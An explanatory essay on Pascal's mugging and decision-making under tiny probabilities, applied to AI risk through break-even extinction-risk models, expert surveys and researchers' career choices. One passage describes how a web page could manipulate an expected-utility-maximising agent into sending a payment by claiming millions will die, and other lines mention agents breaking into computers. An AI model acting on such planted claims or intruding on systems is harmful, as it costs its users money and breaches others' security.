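In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands $5 and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out. The name refers to the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. Yudkowsky's version involves a very large but finite harm instead of an infinite reward.

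### How Pascal loses his wallet

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun and has to rely on arithmetic:

1. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day of life. He counts two happy days as exactly twice as good as one, with no upper limit.
2. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers extra days of life in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that he can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶.
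3. The mugger points out that 10 quadrillion days would be a fair price, since 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 1 day.
4. He then offers 1,000 quadrillion days, or 10¹⁸. The expected value of accepting is 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

If Pascal had been more sceptical, the mugger could simply have promised more.

A sensible victim might answer that bigger promises are less believable. Pascal says this early in the dialogue, while the mugger is still offering money, and Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger never objects. The answer works if Pascal's belief falls at least as fast as the promise grows, so that he thinks a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be kept.

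Yudkowsky doubted that every reasonable way of assigning probabilities has this property. Some theories give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest description. A few symbols can describe a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) more than seven trillion layers high. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the length of the description, so the probability won't fall quickly enough to offset them.

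### The developer's version

Suppose a researcher tells a developer that a planned feature has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity. Removing the feature would cost $50,000. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 10⁻¹² × 8 billion = 0.008. If the developer values a life at $10 million, the expected loss is $80,000, so the developer should remove the feature.

The researcher then mentions the 100 trillion people who might live in the future. The expected number of deaths rises to about 100 and the expected loss to $1 billion, though nobody has learned anything new about the feature. Like Pascal, the developer faces a small, certain loss and a vast possible one, and the size of the possible loss determines the answer.

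A researcher who warns of a harm only partly resembles Pascal's mugger. The mugger decides how large a reward to promise after hearing Pascal's probability, and he keeps the wallet. The researcher usually gains nothing when the developer removes a feature, and other people can examine how the feature is supposed to cause harm. But a company that acted on every such warning would soon receive more of them, some from people with an interest in slowing it down.

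Yudkowsky was also worried about AI systems. A person would dismiss the mugger, but for a machine that strictly followed the expected-utility formula, a tiny chance of saving a vast number of lives could outweigh everything else. A web page could easily trick an agent that reasoned this way by claiming that millions will die unless the agent sends a payment.

### Shrinking a rough estimate

A restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) to argue that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected without it. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate did this by adding ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average of 3.66, to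 every beer's real ones. The same method gives the first restaurant a score of 3.97 and the second 4.70.

The expectation someone holds before seeing the estimate is called a *prior*. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a bell curve, the best adjusted figure is an average of the two, in which the less certain one counts for less:

adjusted estimate = (m/σ² + X/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

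Here m is the prior's mean and σ (sigma) is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible values spread. X is the new estimate and s is the standard deviation of its error. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and co-wrote the paper about the robot and the vase, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky.

Suppose the unexpected harm from a company's releases averages zero, counting unexpected benefits as negative harm, with a standard deviation of $1 million. An analyst estimates that the next release will do $100 million of harm. With m = 0 and σ = 1, the formula becomes X / (1 + s²), so the result depends heavily on how rough the analysis is.

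| Standard deviation of the analyst's error | Adjusted estimate of harm |
|---|---|
| $0.1 million | $99 million |
| $1 million | $50 million |
| $10 million | $0.99 million |
| $100 million | $0.01 million |

For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky assumed that the error in a claim of size X is as large as the claim itself, which gives an adjusted estimate of X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so Pascal should pay less when the mugger promises more.

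This solves the puzzle only if the bell curve is the right prior. With a standard deviation of $1 million, that prior makes a loss of $100 million practically impossible before anyone has looked at the evidence. Karnofsky had criticised a paper by Toby Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg for discounting an argument by the chance that it is wrong, and thought such discounts were usually far too small. Ord replied in the comments that neither the bell curve nor its usual variant suits muggings or the disasters in that paper.

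Under a different prior, the expected harm from a release flagged by a safety analysis can depend heavily on how often the analysis raises false alarms. Suppose one release in 1,000 does $100 million of harm and the rest do none. The analysis catches every harmful release but also flags one harmless release in ten. Out of 10,000 releases, it flags 10 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. A flagged release therefore has about a 1% chance of being harmful, and its expected harm is about $1 million, much as in Karnofsky's calculation. If the analysis flagged only one in 10,000 harmless releases, it would flag 10 harmful releases and about one harmless one, and the expected harm from a flagged release would be about $91 million.

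A developer who hears a speculative argument should ask how often arguments of that kind turn out to be wrong. A company could check its records to find this out for warnings about data loss, but nobody can do the same for warnings about human extinction, because no one would be left to record a warning that came true.

Amodei added that maximising expected value may be the right goal in theory, but that explicit calculations often mislead people, who may do better with rules of thumb. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* recommends being more hesitant to act when the reasoning for acting is less certain. This advice is useful for a donor, who can avoid acting by keeping the money, but a developer first has to decide which choice counts as acting, since releasing a model is at least as much of an action as delaying it.

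### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Monton (2019) proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested this in a 1714 letter. The philosopher Nicholas Smith defended a related view in 2014, arguing that no one can calculate every probability exactly, so a reasonable decision rule must allow a margin of error around zero.

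A simple probability threshold avoids Pascal's mugging, but it can also lead a developer to ignore a large total risk. Suppose an agent could cause a disaster in a million different ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. A developer who ignores every probability below one in 100,000 would ignore all of them, even though the chance that at least one happens is about 63% if they are independent.

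*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a repair called tail discounting. The developer adds up the probabilities of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one and ignores that outcome only if the total is below the threshold. The million small risks would then count. But the weight given to a risk still changes abruptly at the threshold. A 0.9-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone would count for almost nothing, while a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of killing one person would count in full.

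The threshold also has to apply to the combined risk across releases. A developer might ignore a one-in-200,000 risk from a single release, but across 1,000 such releases the risk is about 0.5%.

Monton also argues that we live only once, and not long enough to expect bets with tiny odds to succeed. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because many people make moral choices, and if they all maximise expected value, the rare successes will eventually make up for the failures. The same reasoning is sound for deleted databases, since a developer with millions of customers can expect its average loss to match the calculated expected loss. It is less helpful for extinction, because there would be no later choices to make up for the loss.

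### Every way out has a price

Beckstead and Thomas begin with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years. Then he offers 100 years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

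They prove that any theory of risky choices must do at least one of three things:

- It can be *reckless*, and give up any sure thing for a chance of a large enough gain, however tiny that chance is.
- It can be *timid*, and at some point refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- It can deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

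The same choice arises for harms. One timid theory limits how bad an outcome can be. Suppose a billion deaths score 99 on a scale of badness and the death of all 8 billion people scores 100. A 50% chance of killing everyone then scores 50, while a 51% chance of killing a billion people scores 50.49. A developer who followed this theory would choose the 50% chance of killing everyone, accepting seven billion more possible deaths to avoid one percentage point of risk. Beckstead and Thomas think timidity is especially implausible for harms.

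Wilkinson defends the reckless option, which he calls *fanaticism*. In his main example, a donor can either save one life for certain by paying for bednets or fund research that has an almost zero chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He accepts that funding the research is better because he thinks the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

In one argument for this conclusion, you can either save one life for certain or take a 28% chance of saving four. On a distant planet that you cannot affect, other rescuers will save 0, 1, 2 or 3 lives. They will save none in exactly the cases where your gamble would succeed, and the other three numbers each have a 24% chance. The table gives the chance of each total number of lives saved across both planets.

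| Total lives saved | If you choose the sure thing | If you gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 24% |
| 2 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 24% | 24% |
| 4 | 24% | 28% |

The gamble moves four percentage points of probability from the worst total to the best and changes nothing else, so it is better overall. If events on a planet beyond your influence should not affect your choice, the gamble must also be better without the planet. With a longer list of numbers, the same construction works for a one-in-a-trillion chance, as long as the gamble has the higher expected value. Kosonen gives the general version in *Expected Value Fanaticism*.

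Anyone who rejects the conclusion must either deny that the gamble's column is better or let distant rescuers affect the decision. Wilkinson similarly argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may find that the right choice today depends on how unsure they are about life in ancient Egypt.

But recklessness also has absurd results. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. Kosonen adds that the two principles behind the table contradict each other when a gamble can have infinitely many outcomes, which weakens the argument based on them.

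Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool*, concludes that formal decision theory fails when values are huge, and that people may sometimes set it aside without being irrational. This is the most practical of the answers, though it doesn't specify the point at which the theory fails. The theory surely fails for a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that someone made up on the spot. But it still works for a 1% chance of destroying a customer's data, so a company that cited Pascal's mugging to avoid paying for a $20 backup would be making an excuse.

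### Equally speculative benefits

The mugger may be telling the truth, but he may also be testing people and planning to punish those who pay. If the two possibilities are equally likely and have equal stakes, they cancel out, and Pascal can keep his wallet.

Yudkowsky replies that the chance that paying saves people and the chance that it kills them have to cancel exactly. Suppose there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that paying saves 10³⁰ people, and the chance that it kills them is 0.1% smaller. The difference is 10⁻²³, but multiplied by 10³⁰ it comes to ten million lives. One reader argued that the probabilities slightly favour paying, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

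Ordinary actions raise the same problem, because nobody can foresee their distant effects. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, not knowing that Hitler will be among her descendants. Lenman argued that if the rightness of an action depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which actions are right.

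Hilary Greaves replied in *Cluelessness* (2016) that many such effects do cancel. If a developer releases a model on Wednesday instead of Tuesday, millions of people will finish work at slightly different times, meet different partners and have different children. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might one of the children who would have been born after a Tuesday release. The developer has no reason to expect worse effects of this kind from either day, so it can ignore them. Greaves called this kind of uncertainty *simple cluelessness*.

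In *complex cluelessness*, there are specific but asymmetric reasons on both sides. Suppose a developer makes its agents more careful. They will delete fewer files, but people may come to trust them with power stations, where a rare failure would do far more damage. Both effects are plausible, and no one knows how to compare their sizes.

Suppose the developer thinks the change has between a one-in-a-million and a five-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a chance in the same range of causing one. The net effect could range from lowering the chance of catastrophe by four in a million to raising it by the same amount. Andreas Mogensen examined such choices in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), using a rule that permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable set of probabilities. Under that rule, the developer may either make the change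 or not. Mogensen argued that for the same reason donors may be unable to say whether a malaria charity does more good overall than one that grants the wishes of sick children.

That result is hard to accept, because the same doubts would apply to preventing almost any ordinary harm. Lenman took the problem as a reason not to judge actions only by their total consequences. A developer can have a duty not to lose a customer's files, whatever the loss might lead to in 200 years.

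A speculative harm and a speculative benefit no longer cancel out once there is more evidence for one than the other. Inventing a benefit to offset every argued harm is no better than inventing the harm. A few years ago, someone could have answered the worry that agents would break into strangers' computers by imagining agents that quietly repaired those computers. After the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions, there were documented cases of break-ins, so anyone who wanted to offset them with repairs needed documented cases of repairs too.

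### When precaution makes sense

If nobody can estimate the probabilities, a developer might prefer a rule that does without them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed one in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls. The rule is to compare the worst realistic outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner restricted it to cases that meet three conditions:

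- The decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Pascal's mugging meets all three conditions of the principle. The victim has no reliable probabilities, cares little about $5, and could not accept the deaths of a vast number of people. The principle would require the victim to pay if it were not limited to realistic dangers, so applying it is mostly a matter of deciding which dangers are realistic. A known mechanism is evidence that a danger is realistic, and so is a smaller accident of the same kind.

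Whether AI development meets the second condition depends on which precaution is being considered. A company that trains its agents on stored web pages gives up some speed and a little quality, which it may not mind much. Stopping AI development altogether could mean losing new medicines, which matter a great deal to patients. The principle therefore supports many particular safeguards more clearly than it supports a complete halt.

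In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to broader versions of the precautionary principle. Precautions carry risks too, so a rule against taking risks forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator that spends longer testing a drug protects people from its side effects, but some patients die waiting for it. An agent that waits overnight for permission to install a security update leaves the computer exposed.

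Gardiner's conditions avoid some of this, because they rule out cases where caution means giving up a great deal. They do not help when both options could end in catastrophe. For example, some people argue that a careful company should slow down, while others argue that a reckless rival would then build the dangerous system first. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle for guarding against catastrophes, as long as regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

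### Is worry about AI catastrophe a mugging?

Critics sometimes dismiss warnings about AI catastrophe as a Pascal's mugging. By 2015, people were using the label for any argument that combined a low probability with huge stakes, a usage that *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticized. The original puzzle concerns probabilities so small that no evidence could bear on them.

Most people who warn about AI do not rely on tiny probabilities. In surveys, AI researchers have typically put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% to 10%, and Tegmark puts it at about 90%. Even a 1% chance would be enough to take seriously without counting future generations, since people buy fire insurance against much less likely events.

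However, a high stated probability can be unfounded. If the mugger said "5%", Pascal would still have no reason to believe him. The researchers' figures deserve more weight because many of the researchers know the systems well and some would profit from saying the opposite. But the figures are still judgements, and the researchers may share the same errors. The figures show that the argument does not need a tiny probability, but they do not show that 5% is right.

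Sceptics can argue about the difference one developer makes instead of the total risk. If the total risk is 5%, a single safeguard at one company might lower it by one part in a billion. Balfour (2021) takes this further in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, where a mugger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint. The mugger relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, and the minute chance that an everyday action could affect it, rather than on magic.

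A vote has a small chance of making a large difference. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one-in-60-million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. If the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off each, the total benefit would be $30 billion. One vote would then be worth $30 billion / 60 million = $500 to the country, which is a good return on an hour in a queue. Few people think that this reasoning is a case of Pascal's mugging.

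If a safeguard lowered the chance of human extinction by the same one in 60 million, it would save about 130 of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. Anyone who thinks voting is sensible at those odds cannot call the safeguard foolish only because the probability is small.

Voting differs from the mugging in how the small chances add up. Several million more votes for one candidate may well change the result, but if several million people give the mugger their wallets, the chance that any of them gets what he promised is still about one in 10 quadrillion, because they all depend on the same claim about his powers. The estimate for voting also comes from polls and past elections, whereas Pascal made his up.

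Safeguards against AI catastrophe vary in how closely they resemble Pascal's mugging. If every developer isolated its training runs from the live internet, agents would have fewer chances to break into other people's systems, so one company's precaution is a small part of a collective effort that clearly works. How much credit that company deserves is a separate question. A defence designed for one imagined kind of superintelligence is closer to the mugging, because it will achieve nothing if that kind of system never exists, however many companies adopt it.

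Buying a stranger a pint is a different case, because even if a million people did it, nobody could say whether humanity would be safer or in more danger. The effect of some proposals for reducing AI risk may be just as uncertain. For example, research that makes models easier to control may also make companies willing to deploy them sooner. A developer then needs evidence about which effect is larger, and assuming that more future lives are at stake doesn't provide that evidence.

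## Calculations of whether advanced AI is worth its risk

Advanced AI could make people much richer and help them live longer, but it could also kill everyone. A few economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for these benefits. The chances they consider are whole percentage points, so the calculations mostly avoid the puzzles about tiny probabilities. The largest acceptable chance still ranges from about 2% to 97%, depending on what AI would add to people's lives and how much they would value it.

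### A break-even risk

Let death be worth 0 and a year of life today be worth 6. The 6 comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. The life of a 40-year-old American with 40 more years to live is usually valued at around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year. That is roughly six times the $40,000 the average American consumes in a year.

Now suppose AI would raise everyone's consumption tenfold, but has a probability p of killing everyone. If a year of the richer life is worth U, the gamble is worth (1 − p) × U + p × 0. It is exactly as good as life today when this equals 6, which gives

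p = 1 − 6/U

U depends on how much people value extra consumption when they already have plenty. With *logarithmic utility*, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c. A tenfold rise in consumption makes it worth 8.3, so the break-even risk is 1 − 6/8.3, or about 28%.

With a *risk aversion* of 2, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/c, which is always below 7. Each doubling of c adds half as much value as the one before. A tenfold rise in c makes a year of life worth 6.9, and the break-even risk is about 13%.

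| Rise in consumption | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

The figures of 28% and 13% are the risks that someone with those values would tolerate, not recommendations or estimates of the actual risk from AI. They are also sensitive to the value placed on a year of life today. If that value were 12 instead of 6, the limits for a tenfold rise in consumption would fall to 16% and 7%. The calculation also compares taking the risk with staying at today's standard of living forever, although consumption that grows by 2% a year will rise tenfold in about 116 years without taking the risk.

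### Forty years of AI, or none

In Jones's first model, society chooses how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction each year. It should run the AI for another year as long as

δ × v < g

Here δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction, v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, and g is the growth rate. If δ is 1%, v is 6 and g is 10%, the loss (δ × v) is 6% and the gain (g) is 10%, so society should start. But as people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so v rises. Society should stop when v reaches 10.

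With logarithmic utility, v rises so slowly that it reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, over which the cumulative chance of extinction is one in three. With a risk aversion of 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%. Society then stops after four and a half years, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the cost would be 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up". So with logarithmic utility, the choice between 40 years of AI and none depends on a difference of one percentage point in yearly risk, which nobody knows how to measure.

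His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts the AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once, which economists call a singularity. The table gives the largest risk worth taking.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
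| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. That is about half the 14% from the simple calculation, because people in this model would have become richer anyway.

Jones prefers a risk aversion above 1, in line with much of the economic literature. With logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for a singularity, which he finds unappealing.

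### Longer lives

Longer lives change the answer far more than faster growth does, because extra money is worth less the more a person has, while in Jones's model the 150th year of life is as good to live through as the 50th. Jones supposes that AI halves the yearly chance of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. His model discounts future years at 1% a year plus the yearly chance of dying, so a benefit of 1 each year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 in total without AI and 1/0.015 = 66.7 with it. That gain alone justifies a risk of up to 1 − 50/66.7 = 25%, even for someone who places no value on extra money.

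A doubling of life expectancy is a large assumption. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports an expected gain of about ten years from rapid progress. If life expectancy in Jones's model rose from 100 years to 110, the longer lives alone would justify a risk of only about 4.5%.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes much more. He rejects the comparison of AI with Russian roulette and prefers that of a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, since about 170,000 people die every day as things are. He supposes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do, and would live for about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a risk x of killing everyone raises their life expectancy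 if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. At a risk of 96%, everyone would almost certainly die at once, but the average would still come to 56 years.

This is a statement about averages, and Bostrom does not offer it as a policy. It treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, though few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying now. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 20% with the forecasters' ten years.

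### How long to wait

In Bostrom's more useful models, society can wait while safety research reduces the risk. People also die during the wait, since someone expected to live another 40 years has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year.

Suppose the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a safe launch from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, which is well worth a 2.5% chance of dying first. After 9.4 years, the risk falls to about 19%. Another year would raise the chance of a safe launch from 81.4% to 83.3%, a relative gain of only 2.3%, which is less than the 2.5% chance of dying, so launching is better than waiting. If the risk had started at 20%, the best delay would have been about eight months.

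Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This criticism is a little harsh, because the paper often recommends a pause, but in many of its scenarios the best launch date does come earlier than it would by default. A more practical difficulty is that the best delay depends on the starting risk and on how fast research reduces it. A company that believed its research was cutting the risk by a tenth each year, when it was achieving nothing, would launch after 9.4 years with the risk still at 50%.

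### What safety is worth

Society can also spend money to reduce the risk, an option Jones leaves out of his first paper. In a second, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. Spread over 20 years, it comes to about 5% of GDP a year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

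The 5% figure is for spending that removes the whole risk. If the spending removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be worth about 0.5% of GDP a year. Jones's fuller model justifies spending at least 1% in most of the cases he tries. According to Gilson (2026), Jones is concerned that someone might use AI to make a deadly virus, or that a superintelligent system might wipe people out, perhaps without malice. Only the second danger is unintended harm, so only part of the money would go towards preventing it.

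The spending argument does not depend on assumptions about future generations, because the potential loss to people alive today is enough to justify the spending. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They add that an argument based on all future people would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that a democratic government could not adopt such a policy.

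Spending on AI safety is easier to defend than either launching advanced AI or stopping its development. If a country spends 1% of GDP on safety and later learns that there was no danger, it has lost some money, whereas a mistaken launch could be irreversible.

### Where the probabilities come from

All of these calculations need an estimate of the actual risk. Some of the newest estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked a standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

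| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures are for a catastrophe, and the chance of extinction must be lower. The experts gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, by 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events, gave 70%, and the general public gave 35%. The experts most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

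MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) seems more alarming. Its panel of 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The two panels almost certainly define catastrophe differently, since few outcomes would qualify if the threshold were 800 million deaths.

The best-known older figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey. The 1,321 people who answered a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher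 because a minority gave very high answers.

With a risk aversion of 2 and a tenfold rise in consumption, the break-even risk is 13%. The survey's median is below that and its mean is above it, so whether the calculation favors going ahead or stopping depends on which figure is used.

Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk* put a similar question to people who had chosen to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited by Grace and colleagues took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined, objecting that many of the questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and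 P(doom)?* (2025) found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people are more likely to learn them.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through three ways a forecaster might justify an estimate:

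- From past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Nothing like extinction by AI has happened before.
- From a theory, as astronomers do with asteroids, whose small impacts show how often to expect large ones. There is no such theory for AI.
- From the forecaster's own judgement, backed by a good record. But a record on elections says little about superintelligence.

They add that nobody could detect a forecaster who always exaggerated small risks. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to confidently distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything from one who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%.

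Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The wording of the question can change the answers even more. In 2023, people asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause gave a median of 5% when they answered as a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered as "1 in X".

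Molly Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give a number still act on one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. She also points out that Metaculus, a forecasting site where she worked, put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still predicting that Russia would not invade.

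The Ukraine example is weak, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting works for events of that kind. The point about acting on an unstated number is much stronger, because a company that launches a system after declining to estimate the risk has made the same choice as one that judged the risk acceptable. The break-even calculation also makes the question easier, since the company needs to know only whether the risk is above or below the limit. For someone who accepts Jones's limit of 1.9%, a launch would be acceptable at the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk but not at the median expert's. If the limit is 13%, it would be acceptable at either estimate.

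Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should choose policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. That is sensible where such policies exist, and isolating training runs from the live internet is probably one of them. But this approach can't settle whether to launch a particular system. They accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions. Their main complaint about forecasts is that a government must be able to justify its restrictions to the people affected. But a company that exposes the public to a risk of extinction would seem to owe the public a justification too.

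### What the sums leave out

Bostrom counts only people alive today, and says a full answer would have to consider more. In earlier work he argued that if future people count equally, reducing the risk of extinction can justify even a very long delay.

Jones's first paper counts people not yet born, but gives less weight to later years. If AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as that discount shrinks, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises instead, because all later generations would live longer too. With very little discounting and a risk aversion of 2, it rises from 30% to 91% for a singularity. This assumes that a society that rejects AI never finds another way to lengthen lives. If it found one after a century, the longer lives would justify a risk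 of only about 38%, and if it found one after ten years, only about 5%.

These calculations leave out consent. Bostrom's heart patient can refuse the operation, but whoever launches a superintelligence decides for 8 billion people. Many of them would refuse even if they understood the odds. If surviving the launch added 20 years to every life, someone with 5 years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of death below 80%, while someone with 60 years left would gain only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and notes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch.

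Jones finds the same division between rich and poor. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption to the average American, but only 2.5 years' to someone who consumes half as much. If AI brought 10% growth and a 2% yearly risk, the poorer person would want to start using it, but the average American would not.

That holds only if the growth reaches the poorer person. In Jones's models, everyone gets the same rise in consumption, but average consumption could also rise tenfold if one person in ten consumed 91 times as much and the other nine, who would also be risking their lives, gained nothing.

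## Would it happen anyway? A researcher's job and a company's delay

Jones and Bostrom treat society as a single decision-maker that either launches advanced AI or doesn't. In practice, each person or company controls only a small part of what happens. An engineer can turn down a job and a company can postpone a model, but both may suspect that someone else will soon do the same work. The engineer's or company's *marginal contribution* is the difference their work makes to the outcome. It depends on their *replaceability*, the extent to which someone else would do the work if they did not.

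### Joe Carlsmith takes a job

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that sets it out. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it.

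He joined anyway. AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thinks the good this does outweighs the company's part in speeding up the race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks one employee can do good at a company that does harm overall, but admits this is the exception, since an extra employee usually strengthens whatever the company is already doing.

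Carlsmith lists several doubts:

- Most of the danger may come from models that disobey the document he is helping to write, in which case a better document would not help much.
- He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but that comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead.
- Anthropic already employs a large share of the people who work on AI safety, and they may come to share the same blind spots.
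- His salary, shares and colleagues could change his views. He agreed with Anthropic that it would approve only what he writes about his work there, and he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

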